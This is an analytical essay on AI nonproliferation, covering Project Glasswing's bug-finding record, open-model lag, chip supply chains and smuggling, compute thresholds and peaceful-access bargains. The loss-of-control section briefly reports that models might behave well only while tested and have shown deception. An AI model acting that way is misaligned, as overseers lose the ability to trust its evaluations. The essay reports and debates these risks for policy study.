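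Outside experts judged the results more harshly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has audited Anthropic's public ledger of findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. By November the ledger marked just 217 flaws as fixed, about a third of the number on Anthropic's own dashboard, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Poireault also writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had examined 34 of the 45 reports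 he received, and that 19 of those 34 were not vulnerabilities.

Attackers may also have had some of these skills from the start. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test in which eight other models, some small and open, all recognized one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But the testers gave the models the relevant code, which removed most of the search. As late as July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media, for *More Mythos-like models are coming*, that no open model came close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks.

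In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) judges that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview by September. If he is right, the buffer lasted about five months, slightly less than Graham's shortest figure and within the lag of four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute had measured in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The research group Epoch AI then used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox.

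In October, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people in the industry called the month "Black October". Lambert still thinks the world would have coped if Mythos Preview had been openly available in April, though he is nervous about saying so. The autumn's events can't settle this, because if the damage stays modest, it could mean either that the months of patching worked or that the threat was smaller than Anthropic feared.

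The case does show that a shortage of people limited patching more than a shortage of time did. Another month of secrecy would have produced about 100 more open-source patches, but paying more maintainers might have produced as many without withholding anything. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want the same help for schools, hospitals and power grids. They explain that governments haven't provided it because resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. This admission weakens their case, because a government that can't manage ordinary policy will waste a buffer of any length.

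Glasswing is also relevant to their worry about concentrated power, because a private company chose the roughly 200 organizations that could defend themselves first, without needing approval from any public body.

### Biological threats

Programmers can copy a patch to a billion devices at almost no cost, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. A five-month buffer would therefore be short even for a well-prepared government. Toner accepts that some buffers may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent catastrophic attacks.

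Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a bioterrorist needs more than information. An attacker also has to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and learn skills that no text fully conveys. Governments can intervene at those points, for example by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and such measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

This is a good reason to start screening now, but it doesn't show that screening will be enough. A screen that stops 95% of attempts lets through five out of 100, and 50 if AI raises the number of attempts to 1,000. A country can recover from 50 broken websites much more easily than from one pandemic. Screening is also a kind of nonproliferation, applied to materials instead of models. It works only if most suppliers in most countries take part, because a buyer refused by one company will try another. The critics' best defense against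 biological attack would therefore benefit from an international agreement.

### When the first holder is the danger

A buffer protects people only if those who first hold a capability handle it more safely than those who get it later, which they won't if the first developer cannot control its own model. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this danger, and she is much less confident that people could adapt to machines smarter than themselves.

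Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument to catastrophic loss of control, which they call a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They expect organizations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones, so a system that misread its instructions would fail early and with little harm. They acknowledge that a model might behave well only while being tested, and that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem that better detection can manage.

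The break-ins of July 2026 weaken part of this argument, because they happened before any customer had to decide whether to trust the models. But they also support the case for resilience, because well-defended targets resist both human intruders and runaway models. Supporters of a full halt, however, have in mind a system that could defeat all such defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if such a superintelligence is coming, nonproliferation looks appealing and might even be necessary.

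### What these critics could accept in a treaty

Toner would accept many controls on AI. She considers chip export controls a realistic way to limit who can build the largest training clusters, though useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement. She thinks features built into chips might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. She also has little objection to delaying the open release of a new capability by a year or two so that defenders can prepare.

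Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules, incident reporting and more international cooperation, and they see voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure. They would resist licenses for building models and any lasting ban on open weights, so they would reject much of what the draft treaties contain.

A treaty could still combine measures that both sides tolerate. Members would warn each other when a model showed a dangerous new ability, hold back its weights for a fixed period, and give defenders in every member state early access to it. They would also screen DNA orders to a common standard. Early access would benefit states without frontier companies, and suppliers could provide it without shipping any chips. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance how far they would go, and setting an expiry date on each delay would be one way to do that.

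## Whether the spread of AI can be slowed by controlling its inputs

Toner would accept delaying the open release of a new capability by a year or two, but the delay helps defenders only if nobody else can train an equally capable model in the meantime. That depends on whether governments can withhold something every developer needs. For nuclear weapons, they can withhold enriched uranium and plutonium. The closest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, and specialists disagree about whether chips are similar enough to these materials for the same approach to work.

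### The dispute over excludable inputs

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that AI has no *excludable* input, meaning one that the people who have it can keep from others. They recognize that Nvidia dominates chip design and that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing, relying on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But they expect this dominance to be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up, and they think it is already partial, because slightly older expertise is spreading quickly. Smugglers also evade the controls on chips, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Finished models are software, which people can copy indefinitely and companies earn money by distributing.

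Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Those companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The industry took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and several near-monopolies have survived even though their high profit margins should attract competitors.

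These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Belfield counts the companies that make the input, while Horowitz and Kahn ask how long a determined buyer would have to go without it. A product with a single maker can still be hard to control once millions of units have been sold. A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of fissile material however good its design, but nobody knows the minimum number of chips needed for a dangerous model, and the number needed to reach any given ability keeps falling.

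Horowitz and Kahn add that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old, crude weapon changes the state's position in the world. The value of AI depends on how well it performs. This difference supports chip controls if the aim is to stay ahead, since a rival with two-year-old AI is worse off than its competitors. It doesn't support them if the aim is to keep a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, out of reach, because someone who gets that ability two years late still has it.

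### Where the supply chain is narrow

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) that supply them with data. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers using ASML's lithography machines, which work with light. Memory makers produce HBM separately by stacking thin layers of memory, and TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a base full of tiny wires, a step known as advanced packaging.

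TSMC has most of the world's capacity for the 3 nm and 5 nm processes and essentially controls advanced packaging, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of both the packaging capacity and the HBM, by value, in 2025. A newcomer would therefore struggle to buy these inputs even without export controls.

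China is trying to replace foreign suppliers at every step at once. The table compares the leading suppliers with China's position, as described in the September 2026 update of Epoch AI's study of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, followed by Google, AMD and Amazon | Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic as a 2022 H100 |
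| Lithography | ASML | Export controls block the most advanced machines, and Chinese ones are unlikely before 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT and XMC are only starting large-scale production |

Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It expects another 750,000 to use slower memory and most of the rest to use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before new controls took effect in December 2024. That stockpile should run out this year.

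Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its share would fall to about 1% in 2028, because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply that year, its share would reach only about 11%. Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

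These forecasts are based on company roadmaps and analysts' estimates, and Chinese memory production could grow faster than expected. But the gap is so wide that even large errors would not close it. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces between 12 and 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. On present evidence, Belfield is right about the rest of this decade, but Horowitz and Kahn may be right about the next, when China could have its own advanced lithography machines and Huawei plans to start stacking layers of logic to compensate for its larger transistors.

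China's own chips equal only a small share of Nvidia's output, but they still provide a great deal of computing power. At 40% of peak speed, 880,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which Belfield wants regulators to intervene, in a little over three days. In practice the chips go to many buyers and perform worse than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found in 2025 that Huawei's chips also tended to have many defects, which made large training runs much harder though not impossible. But even a tenth of the chips, working properly together, could finish the run in about a month. Belfield thinks the leaders could attempt a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which would take the full 880,000 about 18 years. China's own chips are therefore more than sufficient to cross the thresholds in the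 treaty proposals, though there are too few of them to keep up with the leaders.

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

When Belfield wrote in 2024, most assessments found that smugglers were moving few chips. Later evidence points to a much larger trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute.

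Every chip smuggled into China is diverted from the legitimate market and then sold to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately from diversions and from sales. Court documents and news reports describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or were allegedly diverted. Epoch AI discounted these cases for false or exaggerated allegations, then assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion, although it considered rates from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000. For the estimate from sales, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells, which gave 700,000.

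The evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. A company co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it imported. The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

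Customs records give some independent evidence of large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling is therefore very likely large, though its size is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

In a case from October 2026, Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, is accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Prosecutors say he told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, neither of which required an export license, and then used freight companies to send them on to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. Such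 servers usually hold eight chips each, so the order would include 216 H100s, enough to finish a 10^24 FLOP training run, the largest that the MIRI agreement would allow, in about four and a half months.

Export controls can tolerate the smuggling of a few percent of the world's AI chips, but that much smuggling would undermine a universal halt on large training runs. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world's stock, so they do little to threaten an American lead. Under a universal halt, 1% of the smuggled chips in one hidden cluster could finish a training run ten times the MIRI limit in about six weeks.

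Chinese companies also have legal ways to get compute. They can rent chips in data centers abroad, which US rules generally permit, and the smuggling estimate leaves these out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a count of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including access to Western clouds. A second estimate, based on how much work Chinese AI companies need to do, came to 2.8 million. Licensed sales could add more. The American think tank IFP (2026) estimates that the US rule of January 2026 could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power that IFP expected Chinese factories to produce that year. Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's output is much higher and would make the two amounts roughly equal. On either estimate, a supplier's decision to sell could matter more than smuggling.

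### How far open models trail

Restricting chips would be an effective way to control AI's spread if developers without many chips fell far behind. China provides a rough test. It has received about 10% of the AI compute installed since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States, according to Epoch AI, yet many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

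In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January, as measured by an index that combines results from many tests. The gap on that index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements vary, but none shows a lag of years. Interconnects describes a gap of roughly three to seven months on the same index since DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model was six to seven months behind in hacking skills in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This is probably because developers can tune their models to tests they have already seen. The real lag may therefore be closer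 to eight months than four.

Most of these comparisons also run every model in the same simple setup. Interconnects objects that companies train their models to work inside particular coding tools, so a standard test may not reflect the performance customers get. The measured gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the real one, depending on whose tools are better.

A lag of four to eight months supports Horowitz and Kahn more than Belfield, at least for finished models. Horowitz and Kahn point out that if open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and routine military work, states have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips. Users also don't need many chips. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

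The lag doesn't measure what chip controls have achieved, however, because nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be without them. It also depends on Chinese companies' choice to publish their weights, which has little to do with hardware. If the companies or their government ended that practice, open models could fall years behind even if China's most advanced models did not.

### Why a fixed training limit weakens

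If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP after *t* years can do what this much computation did at the start:

equivalent FLOP = C × g^t

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that *g*, the yearly gain, is about threefold. After five years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, because 3^5 is 243. With a sixfold yearly gain, it would match a run of 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP. A treaty that kept its limit at 10^24 FLOP would then allow models far beyond what its drafters had meant to permit.

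To keep banning the same models, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit. The table starts with a limit of 10^24 FLOP and assumes an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP can do after five years | Limit needed after five years to ban the same models | Time for one H100 to reach the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | About 10 years |
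| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | About 4 months |
| 6-fold | 7.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 | About 4 days |

It is very uncertain which row is closest to the truth, and the data behind Epoch AI's index show why this is so hard to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 142. Three months later, an updated DeepSeek R1 got the same score with an estimated 4 × 10^24, about an eighth as much. If that difference were all due to progress over those three months, it would imply a gain of several thousandfold a year, which is absurd. The difference comes from the two companies' different choices, so it is of little use for measuring progress over time.

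Comparing models from one company avoids some of this problem. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, used about as much computation as the updated R1 and scored 146, four points higher. That comparison doesn't give a value for *g* either, because nobody knows how much more computation R1 would have needed to gain those four points.

Several other factors make the estimates less certain. Most companies don't disclose how much computation they use. A developer can train on a stronger model's answers, known as *distillation*, and so benefit from someone else's computation. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. And some methods may help large training runs more than small ones, in which case a developer under a strict limit would gain less than the average estimate.

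Even so, training is clearly becoming more efficient, and the MIRI limit leaves little margin. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly six times what the agreement would allow. If efficiency triples each year, a run within the limit could match it after about a year and seven months. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, this would take one year.

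Restrictions on research could slow the yearly gain from better methods, and the table shows how valuable that would be. If they cut the gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a 10^24 run after five years would be worth 1/32 of what it otherwise would be. If methods keep improving threefold a year, they would offset a tenfold cut in the limit in only about two years. The drafters who want to restrict research are therefore right that the rate of improvement is the bigger problem.

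A compute limit would slow some AI research, but export controls may speed it up. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of chips gives Chinese laboratories a strong incentive to get more from the hardware they have, and that they tend to publish their work. A restriction covering only some countries would leave this incentive in place everywhere else. No government has tried to slow AI research in this way, so any estimate of the effect is a guess.

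Horowitz and Kahn also note that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever fears that adding more computation will stop producing rapid breakthroughs. If he is right, the next important advance may come from an idea that works on modest hardware, and chip controls would miss it. The industry is investing heavily on the opposite assumption. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

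### Copying, matching and advancing

People who argue about stopping the spread of AI often mean different things by it. Some want to stop others from copying an existing model, some from training an equally good one later, and some want to stop everyone from building anything better. Chip control is much more useful for some of these goals than for others.

Limiting access to chips does almost nothing to prevent the copying of AI models, because running a published model takes far fewer chips than training it. Chip limits can still restrict how many copies someone runs at once, which matters if the danger comes from thousands of AI agents working together rather than from one model giving advice. To prevent copying itself, a treaty has to protect model weights from theft and restrict their publication. Chip limits would be more effective if the most dangerous models became so large that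 only big data centers could run them, but the speed with which frontier performance has reached consumer hardware suggests that this would not last long.

Controlling chips can delay others from matching a model, but probably only by months or a few years. China has roughly a seventh as much compute as the United States. If compute were all that mattered, China would need about 1.8 years to match the best current American model with efficiency tripling each year, or 1.1 years with efficiency rising sixfold each year. The observed lag is shorter because American compute is divided among several competing companies, and Chinese developers can rent chips abroad, learn from published research and distill American models.

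A chip shortage delays each new AI ability in turn, and better methods help the leader as well as the follower. A follower can therefore stay behind for as long as its shortage lasts, even though it eventually reaches any given level of ability. If a state loses access to new chips but its existing ones keep working, its stock shrinks about sixteenfold in three years relative to the chips on sale. If efficiency triples each year, the same stock can do 27 times as much by the end of that period. The state falls behind the frontier but becomes a greater threat to its neighbors every year.

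The next two years should test how much chips matter to the spread of AI. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from nearly 4% of Nvidia's to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei depends on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If large imports don't make up the difference and compute is decisive, Chinese models should fall further behind. If they stay only a few months behind, Horowitz and Kahn will have the stronger argument, unless distillation explains the small gap. Working Chinese lithography machines before 2030 would also strongly support their argument.

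Chip control is most useful for stopping anyone from advancing the frontier of AI. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Governments could therefore stop most frontier training by regulating a few companies, without first finding every smuggled chip. Export controls can't do this, because the chips are already where the leading governments want them. The US and Chinese governments would each have to restrain their own companies.

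How long a halt could rely on controlling chips depends mainly on how quickly training methods become more efficient. A hidden project running 1,000 H100s for a year would have about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of computation. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25. To match a model trained with 100 times as much computation as GPT-5, the project would need methods about 520 times as efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, reaching that level would take just under six years, and if it grew sixfold, three and a half. If research restrictions held the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, it would take about 15 years. A halt of a few years could therefore rely mostly on controlling chips, but a halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues are prepared for, would also require governments to slow research.

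## Whether peaceful access can be separated from dangerous capability

The proposals that trade chips for safeguards assume that a country can receive AI for peaceful purposes without receiving the abilities a treaty forbids. The NPT could include a promise of peaceful access because inspectors can measure the difference between reactor fuel and bomb material. Several critics think AI has no such difference, and that countries would therefore receive either the dangerous abilities along with the useful ones or very little.

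### Reactor fuel and bomb material

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026) gives the usual levels as up to 5% for reactors that make electricity, up to 20% for research reactors, and above 90% for weapons. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched. The IAEA keeps a bank of reactor material enriched to up to 4.95%, according to its *What is Low Enriched Uranium (LEU)*. An inspector can test a sample to find out what it can be used for, without relying on the owner's account.

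An inspector learns much less from the centrifuges, because those that produce reactor fuel can also produce bomb material once their operators reconnect them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) explains. The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a country that has made 5% fuel has done 71% of the work needed to make 93% bomb material, because most of the effort goes into the early stages. By his figures, the centrifuges that supply one large power reactor could enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 simple bombs, or about 30 of a more efficient design. Enriching enough for the first simple bomb would take about 25 days, plus the time to reconnect the centrifuges.

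The 20% enrichment line is a convention. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Science* that the practical limit for weapons is lower, and want a civilian limit of 10% or 12%. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, find this unconvincing and think any limit should also consider the peaceful uses it would rule out. The dispute matters more now because some new reactor designs need fuel enriched to nearly 20%. One such design, TerraPower's Natrium, would use enough of this fuel for nuclear weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009).

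Governments therefore keep the two uses apart partly by choosing what to supply. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel for ordinary reactors and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and takes it back after use. These arrangements provide electricity without giving the recipients centrifuges for enriching uranium.

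### What AI lacks

In the same Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero argue that AI lacks the hard lines between peaceful and military use that nuclear technology has. A system that helps scientists make new drug compounds could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. One that writes a company's mass emails could just as easily write disinformation.

Critics of the NPT model exaggerate how clear the line is between peaceful and military nuclear technology. Some research and medical work uses very highly enriched uranium, and reactors can run on separated plutonium, so the critics are wrong that bomb-grade enrichment and plutonium reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. But they are right about a more important difference. An ordinary power station never needs 90% uranium, while a chemist looking for a safer drug needs much of the same knowledge as a poisoner.

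*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further, calling civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable". It concludes that governments cannot restrict one while permitting the other, because the two are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts". If so, a treaty would have to rely on monitoring how the technology is deployed rather than examining the technology itself, which would be possible only if a supplier or an inspector could observe that deployment.

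Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, contrast the binary value of a nuclear weapon with the value of AI, which rises continuously with performance. This adds another difficulty, because a supplier of AI has no natural point at which to stop providing better models. Each improvement to the model that schedules a country's hospital beds may also slightly improve its army's supply system, and neighboring countries may object to any such improvement.

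If AI's value is continuous, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, small mistakes in controlling access do less harm than they do with nuclear material. If inspectors miss enough uranium for one bomb, the balance of power in a region may change, whereas a country that receives a slightly better model than it should have usually gains only a slight advantage. On this view, perfect separation matters less for AI, with two exceptions. An ability to design pathogens could be catastrophic the first time somebody used it, even if it did little for the state's general power. Horowitz and Kahn accept the second exception themselves, which is that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead and so have binary value.

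Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what states do with AI than what they possess. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and suggest a similar one on influence operations. Such rules require someone who can observe what states do, and how much a supplier can observe depends heavily on what it has supplied.

### Four kinds of access

A treaty could offer its members a *hosted service*, in which they send requests to a model that stays on the supplier's computers. It could offer supervised computing time, in which members run their own programs in a data center that the supplier or an international agency controls. It could also supply them with model weights or chips.

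| | What the recipient can do | What the supplier can withdraw | What the supplier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Use a finished model within the supplier's rules | All further use, immediately | Requests and answers, unless it has agreed not to look |
| Supervised computing time | Train and run its own models within agreed limits | Remaining time, including a job already under way | How much computation each job uses, and more if supervisors examine the job |
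| Model weights | Run, study and change the model without permission | Only later versions | Nothing |
| Chips | Run or train any model the hardware can handle | Future deliveries, and the existing chips if they need a renewable certificate | Nothing, unless the chips or inspectors report on their use |

Hosting comes closest to the arrangement at Bushehr. The supplier can refuse a request, close an account or replace a model that turns out to be dangerous. But it cannot take back what the recipient has already learned, and a determined recipient could train its own model on the answers. The supplier also cannot always recognize a harmful purpose, because somebody planning to make a poison could ask ordinary pharmacology questions. Hosting therefore lets the supplier intervene when it detects misuse, but doesn't separate peaceful from dangerous knowledge.

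Recipients have good reasons to want more than hosted access. A health ministry may not want a foreign company to read its patients' records, yet hosting is safe largely because the supplier can read requests. Encryption or a promise not to look would protect the patients but make misuse harder to notice. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists benefits of published weights that hosting mostly lacks. Communities in developing regions can study and adapt the model, and more people gain influence over how developers build and govern AI.

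A supplier that hands over a model's weights loses its power to intervene. Klyman and Piliero note that anyone can easily and cheaply remove a model's usual guardrails by *fine-tuning* it, or training it a little further on new data. They think this undermines assurances even from companies that keep their weights private. That seems too strong, because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own computers can inspect the data, test the resulting model and delete that model. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) suggests that such access might allow valuable research without making it as easy to copy the model and remove its safeguards. A treaty could use this kind of access to let a member adapt a model to its own language or hospitals.

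*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes the reverse arrangement, in which developers distribute weights widely and inspectors monitor the hardware that runs them. This would suit countries that have the chips to run models but not to train them. Monitoring would work against forbidden activities that need a lot of hardware, such as training a successor or running thousands of copies. But it would do little about a model that could run on a handful of unmonitored chips and explain how to make a pathogen.

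Supervised computing time gets less attention than the other three. It deserves more because, unlike hosting, it would let a university train a model on its country's own texts and keep the result, provided the run stayed within the limits. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors start by determining whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first, which is much easier to arrange in one shared data center than in every hospital.

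### Ten thousand chips for hospitals

Suppose a country receives 10,000 H100s under an agreement like Belfield's. The country truthfully states in its application that it will use them to read medical scans, transcribe consultations and answer questions about taxes and benefits, and it does so for a year. Then the government tells the operators to pause this work and use the chips to train a general-purpose model.

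The chips can finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, close to the 25 days that the centrifuges supplying one reactor could take to enrich enough uranium for a simple bomb. Belfield compares AI training to uranium enrichment, with chips replacing uranium as the scarce input. In this example, the chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium, because they aren't used up and their owner decides what they make next.

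The government could train the model without interrupting the service. If patients and taxpayers use the chips mostly by day, eight hours of training each night would complete the run in 87 days. Using a tenth of the chips around the clock would take about 290 days. An auditor who checked only whether the chips were busy would have trouble noticing either, since a successful public service should also keep them busy. Belfield describes remote checks that show only whether chips are busy, which protects medical privacy but would not distinguish a medical scan from a training run.

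The 29-day figure assumes that the country installs its chips in one cluster with a fast internal network. If 100 hospitals each had 100 chips and no fast links to the others, a single site would need nearly eight years for the same run. Belfield's on-chip limits could have the same effect by capping how fast chips exchange data, and he thinks suppliers could sell such chips to states they wouldn't trust with normal ones. These chips are probably the closest thing AI has to low-enriched fuel. They would still have to work together in small groups, because the largest models don't fit on one chip, and better methods for training across slow connections would weaken the limit.

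Dispersing chips also leaves the smaller dangers in place. A hospital with 100 chips could immediately run a downloaded open-weight model. In about 29 days, it could also give the model 10^23 FLOP of further training, the most post-training the MIRI agreement would permit anyone. This could be acceptable under a treaty meant to prevent new frontier models, but a treaty meant to keep pathogen design away from everyone would also have to control the weights.

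### Thresholds, tests and narrow systems

Supporters of access could draw a line between peaceful and dangerous AI by limiting the computation used in a training run, testing what the finished model can do, or permitting only systems built for a single purpose.

A compute threshold is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the hospital example shows how arbitrary it can be. The 10^25 FLOP run is ten times the limit in the MIRI agreement, which would forbid it. The same run is a tenth of Belfield's threshold for regulatory attention, so Belfield's treaty would not require the country to report it.

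Any threshold will also block some harmless models, such as a large one that can only forecast the weather, and allow some dangerous ones, such as a small one trained specifically to design toxins. As training methods improve, the models allowed under a fixed limit become more capable each year. A recipient could also install an existing open-weight model above the limit without training anything.

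Capability tests measure danger more directly. An examiner asks the model to plan a cyberattack or explain how to grow a virus, and compares its answers with those of experts. But a model that fails the test may pass after fine-tuning or with better tools. Serious examiners try these methods themselves, though they can't try everything. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody can yet establish an upper bound on an AI's capabilities. A test can therefore show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, whereas measuring a uranium sample at 4% enrichment shows that it can't be used in a weapon without further enrichment.

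Better tests would not stop useful models from failing. A model that understands toxicity well enough to help a drug company will probably fail a test for whether it could help poisoners, and the treaty would have to either deny patients a useful tool or let poisoners have it too. Testing is most useful for hosted models, because a supplier that discovers a new danger can withdraw the model that day. Weights cannot be recalled once they are shared, so the test has to be right the first time. When chips are shipped, there is no model to test, because the recipient has not yet decided what to train.

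Permitting narrow systems works better than critics think. A program that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray cannot plan an attack, however a user phrases the request. Further training would not easily give it expertise in chemistry either, so a supplier could probably share its weights with little worry.

An AI system with a narrow purpose isn't necessarily harmless. One that only designs molecules may be more dangerous than a chatbot. But a clinic with too few doctors may want a system that can take a patient's history, explain a treatment in the local language and write to a specialist. Such a system is close to a general-purpose model. A rule that allowed only narrow systems would approve the molecule designer and refuse the clinic's system, unless officials examined each case. The permission also covers only the program, so a country that receives chips to run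 an X-ray reader can run something else on them.

### Which bargains survive

The objection defeats a treaty that would hand out large connected clusters that nobody supervises, or the weights of models with dangerous new abilities. In both cases the recipient gets the peaceful and forbidden uses together, and the supplier can't take either back. Belfield's agreement withstands the objection only if his inspections and on-chip controls work, because it mainly offers the right to buy chips.

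A treaty could offer its members quite a lot even though, as Klyman and Piliero rightly argue, nobody can sort AI systems into peaceful and harmful ones by examining them. It could offer hosted services and supervised computing time, which let a supplier or an inspector stop a harmful use. It could also allow some transfers. A supplier adds little danger by giving a member weights that anyone can already download, or a diagnostic system that really is narrow. Small groups of chips with slow connections are acceptable too, if the treaty's aim is to prevent large training runs.

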